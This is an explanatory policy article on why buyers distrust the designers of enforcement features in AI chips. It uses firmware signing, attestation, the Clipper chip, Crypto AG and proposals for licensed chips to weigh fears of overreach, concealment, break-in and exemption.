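# Backdoor fears and distrust of the designers of AI chip enforcement features

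## Enforcement features in AI chips and why people fear them

An enforcement feature is a function in an AI chip, its firmware or its enclosure that reports on or limits the chip's use to help enforce a rule, such as an export law, a treaty between rival states or a manufacturer's terms of sale. Governments look to chips because they have little control over much else in AI. Chips are physical goods that a state can count and withhold, while anyone can copy data and algorithms, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. But somebody has to build the feature and look after its cryptographic keys, and for most of the leading AI chips that would be a company subject to American law. In a dispute over the rule, a foreign buyer could then be depending on a feature that the other side had designed.

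Most of the current pressure for such features comes from smuggling. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. The same day the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, signalled support for adding tougher chip export measures to the year-end defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

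### The chips and their designers

An AI chip performs the multiplications and additions that make up an AI model, many thousands at a time. Most such chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which did similar arithmetic for video games. Companies install AI chips by the tens of thousands in data centres. O'Gara and colleagues put high-end data-centre AI chips at less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule aimed at them would therefore not affect phones or cars.

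Few companies can afford to design an AI chip. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost at more than $500 million for a chip on the 5-nanometre manufacturing process, with projections above $700 million for later generations. Nvidia, AMD and Intel are all American. Nvidia leads the market, and its customers have written years of software for its chips, which makes switching expensive. Nvidia does not manufacture its chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, so a second company also has access to the circuits before any buyer does. The designer still matters most to fears of a backdoor, because it writes the firmware and holds the signing key.

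### How a chip decides what to run

Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip's own controllers. It starts the chip, allocates its memory and manages its work, and the manufacturer can usually update it after sale. Malicious firmware could take over the whole device, so modern chips accept only firmware that carries a valid digital signature. The designer creates the signature with a secret number called the signing key, and the chip checks it with a matching public number that nobody can use to forge a signature.

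Nvidia has not published a full account of how its chips do this. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), a team from IBM Research and Ohio State University, pieced much of it together for the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, from patents, driver code and their own experiments. In outline, an update to the chip's main controller goes like this:

1. Nvidia writes the new firmware, computes a hash of it (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit) and signs it.
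2. The chip's owner installs a new driver, the program through which the host computer controls the chip. The firmware typically comes in the same package.
3. When the chip starts, permanent code inside it checks the firmware of a small security processor, which then starts before the main controller.
4. The driver puts the new controller firmware in memory and sends the security processor its address, along with the hashes, public keys and signatures.
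5. The security processor copies the first piece of that firmware and verifies the signature. If the signature is good, this piece runs, and it checks and loads the larger program that manages the chip.

The chip runs only firmware that passes the signature check, and it runs that firmware whatever its contents, because the signature establishes only who approved the code. The holder of the signing key, but not the chip's owner, can therefore change the chip's behaviour years after it was sold.

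This power is limited because new firmware can use only the circuits the chip already has, and somebody at the data centre must load it. An owner who distrusts an update can refuse it, but will then miss security fixes and eventually lose support for new software.

Attestation, which builds on the same machinery, is a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the software it is running, which a remote party can check. Each H100 receives a unique secret key during manufacture, fixed in the silicon. At start-up the chip derives another key from this secret and measurements of the firmware. It uses the derived key to sign a report containing 64 records, each with a hash of some component or setting. The remote party first confirms that the chip's certificates lead back to Nvidia's root certificate and checks with an Nvidia service whether any have been revoked. It then downloads the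 expected hashes from another Nvidia service and compares them with the report, and the chip fails if any hash doesn't match.

Such a check can expose a counterfeit chip or an owner who has tampered with the firmware. It offers no protection against Nvidia, which supplies the identity, the firmware and the list of correct answers. The chain of trust also ends with the manufacturer on the newer Blackwell generation, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). A foreign government that receives a perfect attestation report learns that the chip runs what Nvidia approved, which offers little reassurance if the government distrusts Nvidia.

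### Declared features, hidden features and accidental flaws

People use the word "backdoor" for several different things in this debate. Strictly, a backdoor lets someone other than a device's owner read from or control the device without the owner's consent. A declared feature is one whose existence and purpose the designer has made public, so that buyers can consider it before paying. It can still be a backdoor if buyers have no real choice about it. A hidden feature is one that somebody added deliberately and kept secret. An accidental flaw is an unintended weakness, such as Spectre or Meltdown, which researchers found in ordinary computer processors and the industry hurried to repair.

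A hidden feature and an accidental flaw can look the same from outside, because they differ only in intent. Gu and colleagues studied the H100, which has a "confidential" mode that is supposed to shut the host computer out of most of the chip's internal registers, the small stores that hold its settings and status. They read the whole 16-megabyte range of addresses in four-byte steps, more than four million reads, and found 1,042 places that still returned a value. No public document explains what all of these do. They also found that the chip encrypted the commands passing between it and the host but left most of the accompanying bookkeeping data readable, and in places open to alteration. They reported their security findings to Nvidia and asked it to explain the exposed registers. None of this is evidence of a hidden feature. Some registers have to stay open so that operators can manage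 the chip, and leaving bookkeeping data exposed is a common engineering mistake, but a suspicious outsider could not rule out intent.

### Four fears

The objection that enforcement features give their designer power combines four separate fears. Each fear calls for different evidence, and a remedy for one may do nothing to address another.

| Fear | What people are afraid of | What would confirm it | What would weaken it |
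|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach | The keyholder uses a declared feature beyond its stated purpose | A command, a court order or a change of terms that puts the feature to a new use | Circuits that can do only the stated job; a second keyholder who must approve each command; logs that the owner can read |
| Concealment | The chip contains a feature that nobody has declared | A circuit, a piece of code or a leaked document that outsiders can examine | Inspection of source code and sample chips, with proof that the chips run the inspected code |
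| Break-in | A third party gets in through the feature | A working attack or a stolen key | Repeated failure by skilled independent attackers; a feature with few commands worth stealing |
| Exemption | The designer's side binds others and leaves its own chips free | A law or a version of the firmware that treats home chips differently | The same feature in home chips, with the other side able to check |

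Overreach is easy to imagine because supporters of enforcement features have themselves listed many uses for them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest, as a benefit, that a chip that reports its location to deter smuggling would also give its designer the information needed to deactivate chips in a particular country. They add that a company could enforce its own terms of service, for instance against customers who wire cheap gaming chips together for AI training, and they warn that governments could use carelessly designed features for surveillance. Even US allies worry about this sort of control. CSIS notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have backed away from or reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter, partly because of concerns about US control through its embedded software, though cost and a wish for autonomy also mattered. These cases show how buyers behave when they fear overreach,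 but they aren't evidence that Washington has ever used such control over the aircraft.

Nvidia's location software is a small example of an optional feature becoming compulsory. When Nvidia introduced the software, which can show where its chips are, in December 2025, data-centre operators could choose whether to use it, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool, Fleet Intelligence, for "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI computing power) outside the United States, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US office that enforces export controls. Nvidia did this openly and for a purpose many people would approve of, but the change came within a year and applied only to foreign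 companies.

Overreach is also possible without a new feature. Nvidia can already use its ordinary update channel to send signed code to chips it has sold, and a government could pressure the company to do so. CSIS cites an estimate that a firmware update enabling rapid location checks would cost under $1 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of designing the chip. Modern GPUs already track many of the quantities that a usage limit would have to meter, such as energy or data transfers. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, a bill to make exported chips' locations verifiable, has said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review, to which Nvidia did not respond.

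So a buyer who worries about American control has reason to worry about the chips on sale today, and opponents of enforcement features cannot fairly treat those chips as neutral. But new features could still shift power from the chip's owner to the keyholder. Today an owner can disconnect a data centre and decline every update, and the chips will keep working. If a chip needed a fresh signed licence to run at full speed, the owner would have to keep going back to the keyholder, even though the chip would check the licence much as it now checks firmware.

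Concealment is the fear that Chinese regulators voiced in July 2025, when they summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip it had made for the Chinese market. The company has issued a flat denial. "There are no back doors in NVIDIA chips," it wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The statement may well be true, but it can hardly persuade anyone who doubted the company beforehand, because an innocent firm and a guilty one would both publish it. In the language of probability, a denial should shift a listener's belief only by the ratio

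P(denial, if there is a hidden feature) / P(denial, if there is none).

As an illustration, suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a chip has a hidden feature, and that an innocent company would always deny it while a guilty one would deny it 95% of the time. A denial then lowers the buyer's estimate only to about 9.5%. A company risks lawsuits and lost sales if it is caught lying, which makes its denial somewhat more credible, but how much depends on the chance of being caught, which is small in a closed design. The company might also be sincere but mistaken, because an employee, a contractor or the factory could have added a hardware trojan (a hidden malicious change to the circuits) without management knowing.

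Inspection is better evidence, but it too is limited because firmware can be updated. An inspector who reads all of today's firmware and finds no backdoor still can't rule one out in the next signed release. Nvidia has published the source code of some of its drivers and attestation tools, but Gu and colleagues found that most elements of its confidential computing system remain closed.

Nvidia and its critics partly agree about the risk of break-ins. Nvidia calls built-in kill switches, which let someone other than the owner disable a device remotely, "a gift to hackers", and CSIS reports the related complaint that a chip which regularly "calls home" gives attackers another way in. A thief with the right signing key could send commands to every chip that accepts that key. This is a good reason to avoid kill switches, but Nvidia goes too far when it condemns single points of failure in general,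 because its own firmware signing key is already close to being one. How much risk an enforcement feature adds depends on what it can do. If a chip only signs a reply to show that it is near a certain server, a thief who copies its key can lie about that chip's location, whereas a thief who can send shutdown orders to chips that obey them can close a data centre. Some proposed hardware would improve security, such as encrypted links between chips, which could limit how many chips work together and would also make it harder to steal an AI model in transit.

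You can often see who is exempt from a rule by reading it. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, covers chips "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country". It doesn't cover a chip that an American company buys and runs at home. That is the purpose of an export control, but it becomes a problem when people propose the same hardware as a basis for mutual restraint. O'Gara and colleagues hope that licensing could build confidence that rival countries are all keeping to an agreement, yet they also describe the rules it would enforce as ones "agreed by democratic nations", which would leave China bound by rules it had no part in writing. A secret exemption would be harder to find. The designer's country could sign an agreement covering all chips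 and load its own with firmware that ignored the limits, and its rival would find out only by examining chips inside that country's data centres.

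## The Clipper chip and Crypto AG

The United States has tried both disclosed and secret backdoors in encryption hardware. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but openly give American police a way to decrypt them. By then the CIA had secretly co-owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, for more than twenty years. Foreign governments were using its machines to send secret messages that American codebreakers could read.

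### How key escrow worked

Clipper began with a telephone accessory that AT&T announced in 1992. The device sat between a phone's base and its handset and encrypted calls with DES, then a standard cipher. Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the US government worried criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, hurriedly designed a replacement. AT&T agreed to use it, recalled the DES models, and in return got a large government order for the new devices at more than $1,000 each.

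The White House (1993) presented Clipper that April as a way to protect trade secrets and private calls while preserving lawful wiretaps. It used key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key to a user's messages. Nobody had to buy it, but the export rules favoured it heavily. American law treated encryption products as munitions, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell them abroad. The government made clear it would not grant one for encryption it couldn't break, but companies could export Clipper products freely.

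Every Clipper chip contained a secret number of its own, the unit key, and a second secret, the family key, which was the same in all of them. The government split each unit key U into two shares, A and B, such that

U = A ⊕ B

where ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. Someone with only one randomly chosen share learns nothing about U. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was one of the two escrow agents, and the Justice Department looked after the family key, according to Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*. The other agent was a division of the Treasury. A call, and a wiretap on it, would go like this:

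1. The two phones agree on a session key, a fresh secret for that call.
2. The sender's chip encrypts the 80-bit session key with its unit key. It adds its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum (a short number for detecting errors or tampering), encrypts all of this with the family key, and sends the resulting 128 bits ahead of the conversation. This block is the Law Enforcement Access Field.
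3. The receiver's chip checks the field, and refuses to decrypt the call if the check fails.
4. Police carrying out a wiretap record the field along with the call. They decrypt the field with the family key, which reveals the serial number.
5. They give the serial number to the two escrow agents, and each returns its share of the unit key.
6. The police combine the shares, recover the session key and decrypt the call.

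Each device's unit key never changed. Once the escrow agents had released it, the police could use it to decrypt every call the device had made or would make, so only official procedure could limit them to a single investigation.

A foreign buyer had good reason to refuse a Clipper phone. Splitting the key between two agencies protected users against a rogue official in one of them, but both belonged to the US government and would release their shares under American rules. A foreign ministry that bought the phones would have had no say in that decision and no way to learn of it. It would also have had to trust the cipher, Skipjack, which the NSA had designed and kept secret. The White House still hoped for foreign users, and in February 1994 it announced steps to enable the technology's use "both in the U.S. and overseas". AT&T was the only company that made a full Clipper product, so few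 foreigners ever had one to refuse, and the argument rests more on who held the keys than on any record of lost sales.

One remedy for overreach in AI chips is to require a second keyholder to approve each command. By the same reasoning, this gives a Chinese or Swiss buyer very little protection if both keyholders answer to the US government.

### Blaze and the 16-bit checksum

Blaze wanted to know how the chips would stop someone from using the cipher without sending a usable access field. He could test this because the NSA gave him sample cards containing Capstone, a close relative of Clipper with the same escrow functions, and agreed that he could publish his results. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that a user could bypass the safeguard using only the chip's ordinary functions.

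The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not tell whether the encrypted session key inside the field was genuine. It could only test whether the checksum matched the current session. Blaze's card rejected fields left over from an earlier session key and any field in which he had flipped a single bit. But the checksum was only 16 bits long, so a random 128-bit string had about a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could feed random strings to their own chip until it accepted one, which would take about 65,536 tries on average, and send that string in place of the real field. The phone at the other end would work normally, but police who decrypted the field would find a meaningless serial number and no usable key.

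This attack let owners evade wiretaps on their own calls. It did not let anyone listen to other people's calls, break Skipjack or steal keys from the escrow agents, so it is poor evidence for the fear that criminals will break in through an official access route. It also did not prove that escrow was unenforceable in general, because a 64-bit checksum would have required about 280 trillion times as many tries. The designers would have had to lengthen the field to fit that checksum, since the existing contents filled all 128 bits.

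NIST (1994) replied to Blaze that the technology still met its basic objective of giving users very secure communications while letting police benefit from lawful wiretaps. This reply has some merit, because a criminal who had heard of Clipper could have used another cipher. But forging the field, unlike switching ciphers, let a user keep talking to everyone who owned an ordinary Clipper phone.

Schneier described a trick that could do more damage in court. A caller could send another person's valid access field, and police who decrypted it would identify the wrong person. Anyone implicated by a wiretap could then claim that someone else had sent their field. Designers of location checks for AI chips face a similar problem, since a signed reply is useful evidence only if a smuggler can't get it from a different chip.

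Blaze thinks escrow would have failed even with a sound checksum. The escrow agents would have had to guard a growing database of keys that any eavesdropper would want to steal, and Clipper required special hardware just when ordinary software was making encryption almost free. The government tried several more times under the name "key recovery". By the end of the decade it had given up and relaxed the export rules so that companies could put strong encryption in mass-market products without a special licence.

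Distrust and cost both counted against Clipper, so we can't tell from it how buyers would have behaved if distrust had been the only problem. Nvidia cites Clipper in its case against kill switches, but Nvidia's customers have fewer alternatives than AT&T's had. People who disliked Clipper could encrypt with cheap software instead, whereas a company that dislikes a feature in the leading AI chips has few other chips to choose from and might well buy the leading ones anyway.

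### How the CIA came to own Crypto AG

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer, made his fortune in the Second World War by selling the US Army the design of a portable cipher machine. After the war most countries used his equipment, and the Americans could read their traffic, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history by two technical advisers to the journalists who later exposed the affair. Hagelin then began work on a much stronger machine. In January 1950 his friend William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker, suggested that Hagelin sell only machines the Americans could read and let the CIA control sales of the new ones, in return for $700,000. American officials twice rejected the plan because they did not trust him. Hagelin acted as though they had accepted, and the two sides kept an unwritten understanding through the 1950s.

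In 1952 Hagelin opened Crypto AG in Zug, having moved to Switzerland for its lower taxes and looser export rules. He also arranged the company's ownership to save tax. A holding company in Liechtenstein owned Crypto AG, and a law firm there appeared to own the holding company. In fact the firm had transferred the shares to Hagelin's private foundation, using a form that hid the new shareholder. When people asked who owned the company, the lawyers would not discuss their clients.

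The unwritten deal left the Americans dependent on Hagelin's goodwill. In 1957, with unsold machines piling up, he covertly sold 347 of the new model to countries that were not supposed to have it. Ownership offered firmer control, and in June 1970 the CIA and the West German foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company, each taking half the shares. The Germans withdrew at the end of 1993, and by mid-1994 the CIA was the sole owner.

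*Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of a Swiss parliamentary inquiry by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, explains that Crypto AG exported both "strong" and "weak" devices under these owners. Codebreakers who knew the method inside a weak device could break its encryption with a realistic amount of effort. American and German agencies intercepted the customer's encrypted messages in transit, as they would have tried to do anyway, and decrypted them. The device didn't have to contact anyone or obey any secret command, so a customer who watched it for suspicious transmissions would have seen none.

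Estimates of how many governments bought from Crypto AG vary. *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, puts the number at more than sixty countries. Prix Europa's *SRF Rundschau*, a summary of an investigation by the Swiss broadcaster SRF, gives more than 100 for the manipulated devices alone. Members of the German parliament, summarizing press reports in questions to their government, cited more than 130 governments and a CIA operation that lasted until 2018.

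### Suspicion without proof

In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research and development approached the Swiss federal police through army acquaintances. He told them that American and German intelligence owned the company and that, on their orders, it built weaknesses into devices meant for foreign customers. Both claims were true, but the police could not confirm them, even with such a well-placed witness.

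The police asked the Swiss army's signals office for help, and in 1979 it recommended obtaining a suspect device from abroad for analysis. A neighbouring country provided one in 1982, but by then the police had shelved the idea of a criminal investigation. A year later the signals office reported that it could neither prove nor conclusively refute the allegation of tampering. The machine's logic circuits did not match the description in the user manual, which was consistent with tampering but could equally have been the result of sloppy documentation. The office then concentrated on the security of devices in use in Switzerland, and nobody was left to pursue the question for the police.

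The allegation resurfaced after Iran imprisoned Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, for nine months and accused him of spying. He returned to Switzerland in January 1993, the company dismissed him that spring, and the press took up his story. In 1994 the police questioned Bühler again, along with 20 current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two of them could describe alleged manipulation; the rest had heard rumours. The police traced the company's ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation backed by West German capital, but had not identified the owners when they closed the investigation in May 1995. Two years later, at Crypto AG's request, they sent the company a letter summarising their inconclusive findings.

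From autumn 1993, the Swiss foreign intelligence service had reliable information about Crypto AG's owners and its weak devices, and it was collecting technical details so that it could read the weak devices' traffic itself. But it told the police that it had no indication of foreign intelligence services behind the company. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation concluded that the service had put its own intelligence gathering and its undisturbed relations with the Americans ahead of the criminal inquiry, which it had no authority to do.

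### The 2020 disclosures

The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and SRF published their joint investigation on 11 February 2020, as DW reported in *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm* (2020). Their main source was a secret history of the operation that the American agencies wrote after 2000 with German help. The journalists published only selected passages, so at first readers had to take the history's authenticity largely on trust.

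The Swiss inquiry supplied much better evidence. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, a small parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, obtained the history from Swiss intelligence. The committee had no doubt that the history was genuine, though it found factual errors about Switzerland. It also questioned 32 current and former officials and recovered operational files from a disused wartime facility. The history stops in 1995, but the committee found that Swiss intelligence was still receiving details of the weak encryption methods in the 2000s, with American consent. In the committee's view, this made the Swiss authorities partly responsible for what Crypto AG did. No defence minister before the one in office in 2019 had known.

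The German government's reply to members of parliament, *Beteiligung des Bundesnachrichtendienstes an der Crypto AG und der Operation „Rubikon“* (2020), declined to say publicly when the BND had bought its shares or which customers had received manipulated machines. Bernd Schmidbauer, a former minister in the German chancellery, confirmed the operation in full. The governments that had bought the machines said very little, and Swissinfo suggests this was because any comment would have been an admission of their own negligence. If victims keep quiet, a lack of complaints from buyers is weak evidence that a product has no backdoor.

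### Comparing declared and hidden access

Outsiders found the weakness in Clipper's declared feature about a year after its announcement, because everyone knew the feature existed and a researcher could get the hardware and publish what he found. Public confirmation of the engineer's accusation against Crypto AG took 43 years and came from leaked documents, not from analysis of a machine. The contrast is a strong argument for preferring declared features. But a declared feature doesn't rule out a hidden one, and outsiders couldn't check Skipjack until the NSA published it in 1998.

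The Crypto AG affair is the best evidence for the fear of concealment. It shows that a Western government was willing to weaken a commercial security product and could keep this secret for decades, using a company from a neutral country. Proposals that rely on a neutral manufacturer or auditor for AI chips therefore have to establish who owns and pays that company, which the Swiss police failed to do in their own country. The Swiss authorities were also exempt in a sense, since every check known to the inquiry found that Crypto AG had never supplied them with weak devices.

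The technical parallel is looser. A cipher machine's output travels over radio or telephone lines where a spy can collect it, so a weakness in the encryption is enough. An AI chip can sit in a data centre with no outside connection, where a hidden feature would need some way to send information out or receive a command. Chinese regulators can reasonably cite Crypto AG as evidence of what American intelligence is prepared to do, but it is little evidence of whether a particular Nvidia chip contains anything similar.

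The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation concluded that the Swiss government could be sure of secure encryption only from suppliers that developed and built their devices in Switzerland and were demonstrably Swiss-owned. Even that is no guarantee, because another Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure devices to the federal administration. The government also needed its own experts, and the committee considered the ability to check a device inseparable from the ability to break one. China is likewise trying to rely on domestic suppliers for AI chips. Very few other countries could, because leading chips cost so much to design. The rest must either trust a foreign supplier or inspect its products, as Britain did with Huawei.

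## Proposals for AI chips that need a licence to run

Under offline licensing, an AI chip would work fully only while it held a valid signed licence, which its owner could load without a permanent network connection. The issuer could halt the chip by declining to sign another licence. The agencies that held Clipper's keys had no such power over phones, although they could help the police listen to calls.

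Two American reports made the case for chips that need a licence to run in January 2024. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND wrote *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. CNAS offered its scheme as an alternative to sweeping export bans, which hurt American companies and are hard to enforce. It suggested that the Commerce Department promise chip companies easier exports, perhaps even to lower-risk customers in China, if they built the features in. A supporter's best argument to a foreign buyer is probably that the alternative to a chip that needs a licence may be no chip at all.

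### How a licence would work

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a minimal version that some existing chips might support after a firmware update. It would go like this:

1. The owner reads the permanent ID number of each chip and sends the list to a regulator, by email if necessary. The regulator may also ask who is using the chips, where and for what.
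2. The regulator writes a small file for each chip, containing the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work). It signs the file with its secret key.
3. The owner loads the file. The chip checks the signature, checks that the ID is its own, and checks that the licence number is higher than any it has already used. These checks stop people from forging a licence, copying it to other chips or using it twice.
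4. The chip permanently records the licence number, adds the allowance to its meter and starts work. The meter counts down with every cycle.
5. At zero the chip halts and looks in its memory for another unused licence. If there is none, it refuses to compute anything until the owner supplies one.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues say the RAND report considered metering other things, including elapsed time and energy. They also describe a milder restriction, in which a chip without a licence keeps running at reduced capacity. The idea has a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy licences to unlock certain processor functions.

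Petrie guessed that a company could develop robust licensing firmware in about six months. CNAS wanted a dedicated security module in the chip and estimated that adequate hardware security would take 18 months to four years. The hardware takes longer because the likely attacker is the chip's owner, who can tamper with it in a laboratory.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a later design that would scatter thousands of small circuits through the chip. Each would block an essential operation, such as routing data, until it received its own authorisation. Ten thousand of these circuits would add about 0.5% to the area of an H100. To run the chip without authorisation, an owner would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip. This would hinder smugglers, but it would also make it harder for an honest owner to keep using the chips if the issuer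 became hostile.

### Fixed sets of chips

Kulp and colleagues also proposed the "fixed set", a scheme to limit which chips can work together. Training the most advanced AI models takes thousands of chips that exchange data very quickly. The maker would assemble chips into a pod with fast internal links and only slow links to anything outside. Each chip would connect only to the others in its pod, and would disable itself if it detected altered firmware or an extra chip. A buyer could use the pod for smaller jobs but would struggle to combine many pods into a supercomputer.

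A fixed set gives the designer much less continuing power than a licence does, because nobody has to renew it. If the buyer's government later quarrelled with Washington, the pod would keep working. Repairs are the weak point, because chips in large clusters fail regularly, and O'Gara and colleagues list the secure replacement of broken ones as an open problem. If only the maker could approve replacements, a pod would slowly lose chips after such a quarrel. The same paper also describes a scheme in which a regulator sets a cap on how many chips may connect and can change it later. That would make repairs easier, but the regulator could also lower the cap, and the chips would then automatically restrict or stop their communication.

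Fixed sets are also easier to evade than licences. An owner who tampered with a few chips could use them as bridges between pods, while someone evading licences would have to tamper with every chip. Training methods that need less communication would weaken the limit further. Enforcers would therefore have good reason to prefer licences, even though buyers would have good reason to prefer fixed sets.

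### Licence length and leverage

Suppose a foreign company owns 100,000 chips with 90-day licences whose expiry dates are evenly staggered, and the issuer stops renewing them. About 1,100 chips lapse each day. Half the fleet has stopped by day 45 and all of it by day 90. With N chips and licences lasting L days, the number still working t days after the cut-off is

N × (1 − t/L)

until it reaches zero on day L. In this example the company gets another 4.5 million chip-days of work, as much as the full fleet would do in 45 days. If every licence had expired on the same date, the fleet would have stopped all at once, and the issuer might have had to wait up to 90 days for any effect. Staggering puts pressure on the owner sooner but leaves time to negotiate.

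The table compares other licence lengths. The last column covers a different case, where the issuer is willing to renew but can't for ten days, perhaps because of a cyberattack.

| Licence length | Chips lapsing each day | Half the fleet stopped by | Share of fleet stopped after a ten-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 14,300 | day 3.5 | 100% |
| 30 days | 3,300 | day 15 | 33% |
| 90 days | 1,100 | day 45 | 11% |
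| 180 days | 560 | day 90 | 6% |
| 365 days | 270 | day 183 | 3% |

Short licences give the issuer more leverage but leave the owner more exposed to accidents. Early renewal would reduce that exposure. If each chip received a fresh 90-day licence when its old one had 30 days left, an outage of less than 30 days would not stop any chips. After a deliberate cut-off, half the fleet would take 60 days to stop instead of 45, so the issuer would lose a little leverage. Owners might also stockpile licences. Petrie would prevent this by making them show through attestation that they had used their old licences before they received more.

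Shorter licences give the issuer more leverage, and how much it needs depends on the purpose. A chip stolen at a random moment during a 90-day licence has 45 days left on average, or about 2.5% of a five-year working life, and a 180-day licence raises that to only 5%. Long licences should therefore be enough to make smuggling unattractive, as long as smugglers can't get renewals with false applications. An issuer needs short ones mainly to stop work quickly, for example if a laboratory discovered that a common way of training AI was dangerous. Petrie's later design uses licences that last about a day, and a buyer who was told that these were only for catching smugglers would be right to ask why they had to be so short.

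### Who would hold the licensing keys

CNAS left open whether the manufacturer or a regulator would issue licences. Petrie argues against having the manufacturer issue them, because it might approve too many customers to avoid the bad publicity of refusing them. To protect against a stolen key, Petrie suggests requiring several regulators, or some fraction (such as two-thirds) of an approved group, to sign each licence.

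Bill Foster, the Chip Security Act's co-sponsor, wants to share the keys for a more political reason. In a May 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, he said that scientists he knew abroad distrusted the US government to a degree he "would have never believed". He also said that other free countries would not accept an American president deciding alone who could run AI chips. He gave the example of six countries each holding a share of the key, with any four able to issue a licence.

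If four out of six countries had to agree to issue a licence, three could cut off a buyer by refusing, and a thief would need four countries' shares to forge a licence. If any two countries could issue one, five would have to refuse to cut off a buyer, but a thief would need only two shares. Lowering the threshold therefore protects buyers better against refusal but makes licences easier to forge with stolen shares.

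The six countries in Foster's proposal would be democracies that control essential parts of the chip supply chain, and he wants to keep the chips away from China, Russia and Iran. Sharing keys among the six could reassure a buyer in Switzerland or Malaysia but would do little to reassure one in China.

Even a well-chosen group might not have final control over licences. In Petrie's firmware design, the chip checks licences with the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware and can be replaced by whoever signs the firmware. If six governments shared the power to issue licences, Nvidia could still override them with an update, voluntarily or under a court order. Petrie's later design prevents this by building the public key into the circuits. Because no update could then replace it, losing the matching secret key would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups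 of the secret key in several places, and using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage if a key is stolen.

CNAS also proposed that chip owners prove facts about their work, such as how much computation a training run used, without handing over their data. It also wanted the government to pay outsiders to look for vulnerabilities, perhaps starting with a public prize for breaking the security of today's AI chips. These precautions against snooping and bugs are sensible, but they would not stop an issuer from withholding licences for political reasons.

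### Whether a licence is a backdoor

Luke O'Grady, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, argues that the RAND and CNAS schemes "could effectively create a backdoor that could be exploited by malicious actors". O'Grady fears that attackers could disable American chips everywhere, along with the systems that depend on them, and that people could die if those systems included hospitals or critical infrastructure. Older chips might also keep their vulnerabilities for as long as people used them.

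Supporters can reply that a licence is very different from covert access. The buyer knows about it before paying, the owner loads it by hand, and the issuer needs no connection to the chip and no view of the owner's data. CNAS says its approach doesn't require secret monitoring or insecure "back doors". This is a good answer to the charge of spying, but the issuer can still disable the chip by letting the licence lapse, which makes the licence a delayed kill switch. Petrie openly calls the later design an "off-switch".

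The reply also assumes that the buyer agreed to the licence. Both Petrie and CNAS considered adding licensing to exported chips through firmware updates. Petrie suggested that governments compel owners of chips already sold to install the update, or that it become a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. The chip's protection against old firmware would then prevent the owner from reinstalling the earlier version. Someone who bought an unrestricted chip and later had to accept the update has not meaningfully consented, and "backdoor" is a fair word for it.

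O'Grady is less convincing about break-ins. The article cites Clipper as a case of unauthorised access through a backdoor, but Blaze's attack only let users evade wiretaps. Stealing a licensing key would not let an attacker switch off the world's chips either, because in Petrie's designs a licence can only add to a chip's allowance. The thief could run chips without permission, but to stop other people's chips an attacker would have to destroy the keys or keep the issuer offline until the licences ran out. Petrie suggests that in an emergency the issuer could send licences by satellite or have someone carry them to the data centre on a storage device.

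Licensing could fail in other ways, however. Petrie acknowledges that faulty licensing circuits could block legitimate use. In both of Petrie's designs, a chip loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off. The firmware version might have a spare licence in memory, but the later design restarts from zero and needs a new authorisation. An attacker who disabled the issuer and then cut the power could stop a data centre at once, however long its licences had left to run.

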